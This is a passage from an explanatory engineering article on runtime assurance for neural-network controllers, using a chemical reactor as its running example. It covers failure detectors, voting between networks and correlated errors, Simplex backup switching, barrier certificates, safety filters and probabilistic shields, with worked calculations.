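Requiring both scores to be high prevents many false alarms but also delays the alarm and misses failures. The early average detection time in the last row is of little use because that rule also flags most good runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector which immediately raises an alarm on every run has an excellent detection time.

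The surgical result is the strongest in the table, but it comes from 320 failed runs and only 80 good ones, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 9%. The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately. The detector caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that occurred naturally. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, it caught only 46.2% overall. The wrist-camera detector's overall miss rate of 4.4% would be within the SIL 1 range for a safety function, before counting failures of the valves.

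An average delay of about one second is short compared with the reactor's 1.6 minutes. But a safety function has to meet its deadline in the worst case, and for one type of failure the average was 3.4 seconds. Surgical robots also move fast enough for a failure to show within seconds, while a two-tonne vessel changes slowly, so evidence of a failure may take longer to appear.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports detection delays, in control steps, for 15 detectors on six simulated tasks with noisy sensors, missing readings, sudden shifts in the measurements and stuck actuators. Average delays ranged from 11 to 225 steps, and ensemble disagreement took 27. The shortest delay would be 11 seconds if the reactor's controller updates once a second, but 110 seconds if it updates every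 10 seconds, which is longer than the 1.6 minutes (96 seconds) available.

Nearly all the detectors raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps. A detector that picked 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so a delay of 27 steps is not impressive by itself. Averaging the best detector's score over 20 steps made it better at separating faulty steps from normal ones, but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps in tests with medium-severity faults.

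A plain prediction model did as well as a more elaborate one that also predicted backwards in time, and it raised its alarms slightly sooner. This may be the paper's most useful result for a plant engineer. The paper recommends the plain version, which is essentially a classical residual computed with a learned model.

Of these faults, a stuck actuator is most like the failure of one output channel. The earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues tested this fault in a simulated moon landing. The detector that best separated the fault from normal operation took an average of 45 steps to raise an alarm. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 51% of the normal ones. Even a correct alarm showed only that the lander was in an unusual state, without identifying a stuck actuator as the cause.

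### Can several networks vote?

Voting appears to let a monitor reject a network's outputs without identifying which of them are wrong. Three separately trained networks each compute a joint command for the reactor. If one network's command differs from the other two, the monitor discards that whole command, and the plant keeps running on the majority's commands.

If each of three networks is wrong in 1 situation in 100, independently of the others, at least two are wrong at once in about 3 situations in 10,000. If all three share a tenth of their errors, this rises to about 12 in 10,000. When two networks make the same mistake, the monitor also flags the correct one as faulty.

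In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence decision. The researchers ran all of them on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Professionals might have made different mistakes from the students. Still, programmers working separately had difficulty with the same inputs, so an engineer can't simply multiply the programs' failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

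Trained models have more in common than those students did, because they often learn from the same data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several kinds of model trained on the same data, including models that predict numbers, as a controller does. The models' errors were all positively correlated, and the correlation between its two neural networks was strong. The models differed very little when they shared inputs that predicted the answer well. Three networks that read the same thermometer and learn from the same batches are likely to behave in much the same way.

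Most other recent measurements concern large language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.83 between pairs of 15 smaller models that estimated quantities, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

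In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

The evidence is mixed on whether buying networks from different makers would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors, but the study of quantity estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes,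 so using better models does not solve the problem.

A correlation of 0.77 would leave a voting monitor with little disagreement to detect. Suppose two reactor networks had errors of the same typical size and that correlation. If one gave a feed command 0.32 too high, the other's would be about 0.25 too high on average, a gap of only 0.07. Averaging three such networks would reduce the typical error by only 8%. The correlation could be different for a reactor, because answering questions is a very different task from controlling valves, so engineers would have to measure it on the plant's own difficult cases.

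A monitor can choose between two networks instead of having them vote. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes such a monitor for two runway networks, which were tested in advance to find where each was reliable. One had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other was less accurate far out on the opposite side. The monitor uses these results to select a network for the current situation. The method depends on tests that cover the situation, so it offers little protection in situations nobody foresaw.

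### Which alarms justify a narrow response?

| Monitor | What an alarm identifies | Response it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wire test, or valve position compared with command | One channel or actuator | Narrow, if the plant is safe without it |
| Plant residuals with distinct signatures | One actuator, sensor or piece of equipment | Narrow for an actuator; wide for a sensor that the network reads |
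| Range or rate limit | One bad command | Wide, unless that output has its own network |
| Physical consistency check | A dangerous combination of commands | Whatever removes the danger, then wide if it returns |
| Joint test against a reference model | A wrong joint command | Wide |
| Unfamiliar-input or failure detector | A situation in which the network may be wrong | Wide |
| Vote between networks | One network, if the majority is right | Replace all of that network's outputs |

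The monitors that support a narrow response mostly detect faults outside the network. For errors inside it, the network's structure matters more than the monitor's quality. If the feed valve had its own network, an out-of-range feed command would be a reason to shut off only the feed, provided that the other networks did not use a sensor that might have caused the error.

A wide response can start as soon as the joint test raises an alarm. But it takes all four outputs away from the network, so fixed safe values or a backup controller must then set the coolant and keep the agitator turning.

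## Can a simpler controller take over from a learned one?

A simpler controller can take over safely if it starts while the plant is still in a state that it can handle. The standard design for such takeovers is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new control software on running equipment. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its applications. It has three parts:

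- The learned controller runs the plant in normal operation. Nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the plant safe, provided that it starts from one of a known set of states, the recoverable set.
- The decision module is a monitor with a switch. At each step it sends one controller's joint command to the actuators.

The backup controller can be very simple. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre as its backup, rolling the aircraft and pulling up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

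*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a small rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, with braking of 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. The researchers add a safe distance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for obstacles between the sensors' lines of sight, so at top speed a state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. A rover at full speed 0.15 m from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. A monitor that switches to the backup only in such a state always switches too late. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls it a common error to treat these states as recoverable because they are still safe.

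At each check, the decision module tests whether the learned controller could take the plant out of the recoverable set before the next check. If it could, the backup takes over. The safety proof goes step by step. If the plant is in the recoverable set at one check, whichever controller the module selects will keep it there until the next.

### Why the network needs no diagnosis

The decision module tests the plant's state or the effect of the proposed joint command, so it doesn't have to identify which feature, weight or output is wrong. When it switches to the simpler controller, it replaces all the outputs together.

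The wrong joint command from the earlier example, with the feed at 0.72 and the coolant at 0.30, warms the vessel by 0.03 K/s, or 0.3 K in ten seconds. At 74 °C, that much warming leaves the vessel within the recoverable set, so the decision module lets the command through. If the commands stayed the same, the vessel would warm for several minutes before the backup took over. Simplex would still prevent the accident, but the learned controller may have spoiled the batch by then.

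A backup controller takes over every output of the learned controller it replaces, but not necessarily the whole plant. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), each robot or vehicle has its own learned controller, backup and decision module, so one robot or vehicle can switch to its backup while the others keep using their learned controllers.

### How late can the switch come?

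Suppose the reactor's temperature must stay below 100 °C. The backup puts all four outputs in their safe positions, but the temperature can still rise by 4 K after it takes over. The worst commands the learned controller could give would raise the temperature at 0.05 K/s, and the decision module checks the temperature every 10 seconds.

The backup has to start by 96 °C to leave room for its 4 K of overshoot. The learned controller may also raise the temperature by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 K between checks. The decision module must therefore switch if it finds the vessel at or above

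100 − 4 − 0.5 = 95.5 °C.

The overshoot depends on how quickly the backup stops the rise. If the backup reduces the rate steadily from 0.05 K/s to zero over 160 seconds, the temperature rises by 0.05 × 160 / 2 = 4 K. A weaker backup that takes twice as long lets the temperature rise by 8 K.

| Case | Rise before the next check | Overshoot under the backup | Switch by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 0.5 K | 4 K | 95.5 °C |
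| Check every 60 seconds | 3 K | 4 K | 93 °C |
| Backup takes twice as long | 0.5 K | 8 K | 91.5 °C |
| Both changes | 3 K | 8 K | 89 °C |

If the thermometer can read 1 K too low, each limit falls by another degree.

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Technical-Report*, treat whether the checks come often enough and whether the backup brings the plant back within a set time as separate proof problems. They show how to generate both proofs automatically.

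The worst-case rate must be chosen as carefully as either of these. In the reactor, 0.05 K/s corresponds to 400 kW of heat with no cooling, twice the normal heat of reaction. If unreacted material has built up and the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C, a vessel with its coolant valve shut heats faster than that above 80 °C. The original case allows for 90 seconds of heating at the full rate, with 10 seconds before the next check and the equivalent of 80 seconds in overshoot. Using the faster rate for those 90 seconds lowers the limit from 95.5 to about 90.6 °C, and the limit would be lower still because the reaction speeds up during the overshoot.

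The reactor also has a separate safety system that trips at 85 °C, so a backup that started at 95.5 °C would be too late to prevent that trip. To prevent it, the engineer has to use 85 °C as the limit in the calculation, which puts the switch to the backup at 80.5 °C. If the takeover fails, the safety system can still act.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex adds a rule for switching back automatically and retrains the network while the backup runs the plant.

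The decision module can use either of two proposed rules to return control to the network. It can simulate the network and the plant for a number of steps and return control if no new takeover would occur, or it can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. The rover uses the distance rule, returning control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for another five steps at full speed. Neither rule affects the safety proof, as long as control never returns in a state where the decision module would immediately take it back.

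The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching between controllers. If the simpler controller takes over at 80.5 °C and returns control at 70 °C, the learned controller then keeps control for at least 10.5 / 0.05 = 210 seconds, since the reactor heats by at most 0.05 °C per second. Returning control at 80 °C would guarantee only 10 seconds.

Rapid switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller stabilises it alone, because every switch may enlarge the deviation before the new controller reduces it. If a deviation can triple after a switch and then decays with a time constant of 100 seconds, it is certain to be smaller than it was at the switch only after 100 × ln 3, or about 110 seconds. The proofs in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) require a minimum time of this kind between switches. In a Simplex system, only the backup can be guaranteed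 a minimum time in control, because the decision module must be free to override the learned controller at any check.

During retraining, the network's commands do not reach the plant. The training procedure simulates the effect of each command and penalises any that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set. In a test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks without this penalty, replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and training on that instead. These networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with the penalty gave none.

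In the rover experiment, the backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which provided a retraining update. The researchers also ran the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. After retraining, the number of runs that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 updates, the average score was slightly worse than before retraining, although would-be takeovers had fallen to 79.

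A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately under-trained network. The backup, which switched off the insulin pump, had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The safety proof covers the plant throughout, but it doesn't show that retraining will improve the network. Both experiments tested the network in situations like those in which it had just been retrained, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places. Repeatedly handing control back can also delay repairs at the reactor if the network keeps losing control to the backup because the cooling jacket is dirty. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a stricter procedure, which treats the learned controller as faulty once it cannot supply commands that lead back to the backup's region. A stored sequence then brings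 the plant back, and the backup keeps control permanently.

### When nobody can verify the backup

The proof fails if the backup doesn't work from every state in the recoverable set. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that many designs assume a verified backup and lose all their safety guarantees if that assumption is wrong. Overly cautious verification may also prove only part of the true recoverable set, which makes the decision module switch to the backup more often than necessary. Their method therefore starts with a small proven set and tries to enlarge it while the plant runs. When the learned controller gives a command that would take the plant out of the set, the backup takes over and the software checks whether the backup could have recovered from the resulting state. If it could, the set grows. If not, the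 software searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the set.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the verified backup altogether. Their decision module always holds a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes one joint command.
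2. The backup adds a sequence of commands that should keep the plant safe afterwards.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, including what happens if its last command continues for ever.
4. If every state is safe, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If the check fails or takes too long, the old sequence stays.
5. The actuators receive the next command in the stored sequence.

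The plant remains safe even if both controllers are wrong, because only a checked sequence can replace the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup always finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

The researchers tested the design on simulated robots crossing a circle. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed sequence 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the minimum of 1.7. The researchers also simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other with a required separation of 1,500 feet, using neural networks for collision avoidance as the unverified backup.

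| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay closer to their direct routes. Its small margins show that it intervenes late, so its model has to be accurate. In the 15-aircraft simulation, a one-foot error would have violated the separation limit.

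Speed is another difficulty, because the simulation ran only about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, but a right-angle turn at the networks' strongest setting takes 30 seconds. A real system would need faster code or several processors. Late checks would not make the system unsafe, but the aircraft would spend more time on stored commands. The robot checks were much faster, taking about 2 milliseconds with disturbances included.

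For the reactor, a stored sequence of commands could end with all four outputs in their safe positions. The commands are fixed in advance, so they would not adjust if the vessel behaved differently from the simulation. A conventional backup controller could reduce the coolant flow as the temperature fell, and so avoid leaving cold, unreacted material in the vessel.

### Calculating the switch from a barrier certificate

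Engineers can describe the backup's recoverable set with a barrier certificate instead of simulating the backup at every step. This is a function *B* of the plant's state that is zero or negative inside the set and cannot rise above zero while the backup is in control. If temperature alone described the reactor's state, *B* = *T* − 96 would work.

*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching condition from a Taylor expansion, which estimates where *B* will be after one control period Δ:

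*B*(*t* + Δ) ≤ *B*(*t*) + Δ*B*′(*t*) + ½Δ²*M*.

Here *B*′ is the rate of change under the current command and *M* is a limit on how fast that rate can change. The backup takes over if the right-hand side is above zero. At 0.03 K/s, with a 10-second period and *M* = 0.001 K/s², the reactor would switch to the backup at 96 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 95.65 °C. It would switch slightly later than it would with a 95.5 °C threshold because the calculation uses the actual heating rate instead of the worst-case rate. The calculation also takes much less computing than a simulation.

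The design was tested in a detailed simulator of microgrids, which are small electricity networks with their own generation. The learned controllers were neural networks. On average, the simpler controller took over only a few control periods before a safety violation would have occurred. The design kept the microgrids safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller and the decision module had only an approximate model of the microgrid. The proof for approximate models requires a known limit on the model's error.

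### Controllers that have to get worse before they recover

Some learned controllers can recover from a fault only by first moving further from the normal state. If a spacecraft's actuator starts pushing in the wrong direction, the first correction increases the error. An adaptive controller can use that response to identify the fault, but a decision module that switches to the simpler controller at the first excursion cuts it off before it can do so.

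*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tested a learned controller in a simulated spacecraft. Within the range covered in training, it recovered from 97.8% of reversed-actuator faults and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not adapt recovered from none. But a shield that switched to a safe holding mode and stayed there could stop even this capable controller from acting. Shojaei therefore proposes a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the controller a limited time to recover before the shield takes over. The certificate kept the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. Outside the training range, the controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults after retraining, so the shield would have more failures to catch.

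The certificate uses split conformal prediction, the method described earlier for setting failure-detector thresholds. In the reactor, an engineer might allow brief excursions above 75 °C. If the slowest of 19 good recoveries took 70 seconds, a 70-second deadline would interrupt a similar good recovery at most one time in 20. The deadline must also expire before the vessel reaches the switching limit of 80.5 °C, so that the backup can still save the plant. At 0.05 K/s, the vessel takes 110 seconds to heat from 75 to 80.5 °C, so a 70-second deadline is short enough. If good recoveries sometimes took 150 seconds, no deadline could both let them finish and leave the backup enough time in the worst case.

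A deadline can also come from a model instead of past recoveries. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the time a controller needs to return to the safe set. In its example, the limit was 2.324 seconds and the controller took 0.528 seconds. A controller with no margin for the unknown parameter returned in 0.707 seconds but then left the safe set again. A deadline should therefore require the plant to return to the safe set and stay there.

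### Where a takeover can fail

A wrong plant model can make the switching limit too high. If scale in the cooling jacket doubles the time the backup needs, a takeover at 96 °C lets the reactor reach 104 °C. The engineer can calculate a limit of 91.5 °C for a dirty jacket, but has to know how dirty it can get. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes Simplex variants for several kinds of mismatch. L1-Simplex and RSimplex use backups that tolerate errors in the model, and Net-Simplex allows for network delays up to a known maximum.

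This arrangement can fail if the network and the decision module share a sensor. If both use the corroded thermometer, which reads 12 °C too low, the decision module will register 95.5 °C when the vessel is at 107.5 °C. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the plant's full state, so their proof doesn't cover this case. The reactor's decision module needs its own thermometer, preferably of a different type.

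Running the backup on the same computer as the learned controller is a similar risk. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the backup and the decision module must run correctly. *S3A* describes a design that moves both to a separate chip. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, keep everything on one chip but use a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts. The network runs in one part, and the backup, the monitor and the connections to sensors and actuators are in the other. They demonstrated this on a physical pendulum and a rover. The isolation protects the backup from a crash in the network's software, but not from a failure of the chip or its power supply.

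A sound backup may still be too weak to recover the plant from the state it is in when the backup takes over. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the backup to have more control authority than the learned controller so that it can undo what that controller did. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% at each step and the safe limit is 30 K. Holding the plant at the limit takes a correction of 3 K per step. A backup that can manage only 2 K per step can recover from deviations of up to 20 K, so a plant at 25 K will eventually exceed the limit even though it is still safe when the backup takes over.

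The backup inherits the reactor's unreacted material as well as its temperature. Without cooling, a vessel at 88 °C holding unreacted material that can release 120 MJ would warm by 15 K, to 103 °C, even if the backup closed the feed at once. If the coolant valve has jammed, no command can prevent this. The decision module therefore needs an estimate of the unreacted material, and must switch to the backup at a lower temperature when there is more of it.

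A backup controller can also break a second limit while recovering from the first violation. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, distinguishes this failure from recovery that starts too late. For example, a backup that empties an overfull tank too quickly could flood the next one. An engineer who tests only the limit that triggered the recovery would miss this.

Sometimes several backups work better than one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a vehicle with several backup controllers, each able to recover from different states. The vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path. A backup took over once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds. The timing still needs a worst-case analysis.

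For other machines, the timing of the takeover matters as much as the choice of backup controller. A running robot may recover if the switch happens at one point in its stride but not at another. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies a region around a trusted recovery movement and times the switch so that the robot enters that region.

Some plants have no simple controller that is safe from most of the states they normally visit. Mehmood and colleagues note that standard methods can construct a backup controller when the plant and its limits are linear, but there is no direct method for nonlinear ones. Checking commands at run time avoids the need for a proof in advance, but the plant must still start with a safe sequence of commands. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, so the initial safe sequence in the F-16 tests was to fly in circles indefinitely.

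Taking over is even harder in an artificial pancreas, because the backup can stop the insulin but cannot remove what the patient has already received. The backup must therefore take over before the learned controller gives too large a dose, when the patient's blood sugar may still be normal.

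## Can unsafe commands be corrected without switching the learned controller off?

A safety filter between the network and the actuators can correct unsafe commands while the network keeps running the plant, if engineers can write the hazard as a limit on the joint command and the actuators can always meet that limit. The filter lets acceptable commands through and changes the others as little as possible, whereas a backup controller would replace all the network's outputs. Like the backup, the filter works without a diagnosis of the fault, but its corrections may not show which part of the joint command was wrong.

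### Limits on one command at a time

The simplest correction is a clamp, which replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If the feed valve may open to 0.8, a command of 0.95 becomes 0.8. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes such hard clamps from smooth ones, which make the command approach its limit gradually. A smooth clamp avoids an abrupt cut-off but alters acceptable commands. For example, tanh, which has limits of −1 and 1, turns 0.5 into 0.46. A rate limit restricts how much a command can change from one step to the next. If the feed valve may move by at most 0.012 a second and the controller acts every 10 seconds, the valve command may change by at most 0.12 per step.

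Like the range-limit monitors described earlier, separate limits miss commands that are dangerous only in combination, such as high feed with low coolant. Suppose that at some moment safety requires

coolant − 2 × feed ≥ −0.5.

Separate limits could guarantee this, for example by keeping coolant at 0.25 or more and feed at 0.375 or less. No other pair of limits allows a larger share of the combinations that the joint rule permits, but this pair still forbids 44% of them, such as a feed of 0.6 with coolant at 0.8.

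### From a limit on the plant to a limit on the commands

Engineers can derive such a rule from a barrier function, a number *h* that they calculate from the plant's state. It is positive while there is some safety margin left and zero at the edge of the safe set. (The barrier certificate described earlier has the opposite sign and applies to one known backup controller.) The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

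where α is a function that is zero at *h* = 0 and increases with *h*. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge. A plant that starts inside the safe set and always obeys this condition can't leave it. If some permitted command meets the condition in every state in the set, *h* is a control barrier function.

A barrier function for the reactor works better if it uses the worst-case temperature, *T*w, which the contents would reach if all the unreacted material reacted and no heat escaped. Temperature alone is a poor choice because it leaves out the unreacted material. The reaction doesn't change *T*w, because it only turns chemical energy into heat. Adding reactant raises *T*w, and cooling lowers it.

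Let the reactant be more concentrated than before, so that a fully open feed valve adds 800 kW of potential heat, while a fully open coolant valve still removes 400 kW. The contents take up 8,000 kJ for each degree. Ignoring the heater,

d*T*w/d*t* = (800 × feed − 400 × coolant) / 8,000 = (2 × feed − coolant) / 20 K per second.

In this example, *h* = 100 − *T*w and α(*h*) = 0.0025*h*. When *T*w is 90 °C, the margin *h* is 10 K, and *T*w may rise by at most 0.025 K per second. Multiplying this limit by 20 gives the rule above, coolant − 2 × feed ≥ −0.5.

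### The nearest acceptable command

At each step, the filter finds, among the joint commands that satisfy the rule and the actuator limits, the one closest to the network's proposal, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Minimising that sum under linear constraints is called a quadratic program.

Suppose the network proposes a coolant command of 0.2 and a feed command of 0.6, or (0.2, 0.6). The left side of the rule is then 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, which is 0.5 too low. The shortest path to an acceptable command raises coolant by one unit for every two units that it lowers feed. A step of size λ along this path raises the left side by (1² + 2²)λ = 5λ, so λ has to be 0.1:

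(0.2, 0.6) + 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.3, 0.4).

The filter has changed both outputs. If only the feed command had been wrong, the smallest sufficient correction would have been (0.2, 0.35). If only the coolant command had been wrong, it would have been (0.7, 0.6). As with the physical consistency check, the rule doesn't show which of these is right.

The engineer can change how the filter divides the correction by giving the outputs different weights. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) uses a formula in which each output's change is proportional to its coefficient in the rule divided by its weight. If feed has four times the weight of coolant, the filter returns (0.45, 0.475). The weights can reflect which valve is easier to move, but they don't show which command is at fault.

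Actuator limits also change the corrected command. If the coolant valve starts at 0.2 and can open by only 0.06 in one step, it stops at 0.26 and the feed has to close to 0.38. Autenrieb and colleagues' algorithm repeats this redistribution until the rule holds, which takes at most one pass per actuator. The filter should handle the limits and the rule together. If the network outputs an impossible feed of 1.4 with coolant at 0.2, the filter returns (0.62, 0.56). Clamping the feed to 1 first gives (0.46, 0.48), which is also safe but is no longer the closest safe command to the network's original output.

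If the network keeps proposing (0.2, 0.6), the correction grows as the margin shrinks:

| Worst-case temperature | Fastest rise allowed | Coolant and feed after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 °C | 0.05 K/s | 0.20, 0.60 (unchanged) |
| 85 °C | 0.0375 K/s | 0.25, 0.50 |
| 90 °C | 0.025 K/s | 0.30, 0.40 |
| 95 °C | 0.0125 K/s | 0.35, 0.30 |
| 100 °C | 0 | 0.40, 0.20 |

The rule doesn't include the agitator, so the filter always passes the agitator's command unchanged. But the rule is valid only when the contents are well mixed. If the error that opened the feed valve also stopped the agitator, the filter would keep satisfying the rule even though the rule was no longer valid.

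### Active set invariance filtering

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls this method active set invariance filtering. A set of states is invariant if a plant that starts in it stays in it. The guarantee requires that obeying the rule keeps the plant in the safe set, and that some permitted command satisfies the rule from every state in the set.

The reactor's rule meets the second requirement if its valves can move fast enough. With the feed closed and the heater off, the worst-case temperature can't rise even if the cooling fails. The requirement can be much harder to meet in other plants. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that finding such a set becomes difficult once the actuators have limits, and that exact methods quickly become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Their design starts from a small set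 already known to be safe, then simulates a backup manoeuvre to check whether the aircraft could return to that set from its current state.

Their system, Guardrails, blends the proposed command with the backup's command instead of solving an optimisation problem, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In the reactor, moving a quarter of the way from (0.2, 0.6) to a backup command of (1, 0) would give (0.4, 0.45). This command satisfies the same rule as (0.3, 0.4) but divides the correction differently between the two values.

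Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. Guardrails enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. Flights on a real aircraft are stronger evidence than a simulation, but Guardrails was supervising a human pilot, so they don't show how it would handle a neural network's errors.

The function α determines how early a filter intervenes. With α(*h*) = 0.0025*h*, the filter starts correcting the command (0.2, 0.6) when the worst-case temperature passes 80 °C. With α(*h*) = 0.025*h*, it starts at 98 °C, and the valves then have to move ten times as fast. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for industrial systems in which one parameter sets this trade-off. The paper also offers a faster, learned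 approximation for when computing time is limited, but the safety guarantee covers only the exact version.

Correcting a command takes little computing time when there is only one safety rule. For 32 outputs, Autenrieb and colleagues' method took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, compared with just over 0.5 milliseconds for two general-purpose solvers. All three would be fast enough for a reactor that updates its commands every 10 seconds. The method's main advantage is that the number of outputs limits the number of steps in the calculation. The timings come from MATLAB and don't establish a worst case for a particular controller. The method handles only one safety rule at a time, so a plant with several rules needs a more general solver.

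### Shields for controllers that choose from a list

Some learned controllers choose from a list of actions instead of setting valves continuously. A controller for the reactor might choose between adding a dose of reactant, waiting and cooling. Designers can limit its choices with a shield, which holds a set of permitted actions for each state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as leaving permitted actions unchanged and replacing any other action with a permitted one. In that design, the replacement is the permitted action that the controller rates highest.

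A shield can also cover joint commands if the designer divides each output into levels. The list of joint actions then grows quickly, since ten levels for each of the reactor's four outputs give 10,000 combinations in every state.

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can block most actions when nearly everything carries some risk. A common alternative blocks only actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor, but it doesn't guarantee an overall level of safety because small risks add up. If each of 20 doses had a 1% chance of causing a runaway reaction, the batch would have an 18% chance of one.

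Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the probability of harm within a limit in every case and avoid interfering with any safe controller. Suppose half of all batches use a fast-reacting material and half a slow one, and the limit on harm is 50%. With either material, the controller can follow a cautious recipe or a reckless one that always causes harm. A controller that is reckless only with the slow material just meets the limit, but one that is reckless with both exceeds it. When a slow batch arrives, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done with a fast one. If it permits the reckless recipe for both materials, it fails to prevent the second controller from exceeding the limit. If it blocks the recipe for slow batches, it interferes with the first controller, which was within the limit.

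The researchers propose a shield that permits as much as it can without losing the guarantee. For example, it could allow the reckless recipe with only one of the two materials. Building such a shield can require a large record of past situations and actions.

Shields also require the probability that each action will lead to each outcome. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that designers seldom have these probabilities, and estimates them from samples. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from a fixed set of recorded data. With a confidence level of 95%, there is still up to a 5% chance that the shield permits an action it should have blocked. Allowing for error in the estimates may also make the shield block more actions than it would if the designer knew the true probabilities.

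### Networks that satisfy constraints by design

If engineers add a filter after training, the network hasn't learned to work with the filter's corrections. They can instead build the constraints into the network. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that only penalising violations during training doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the constraints once it is in use.

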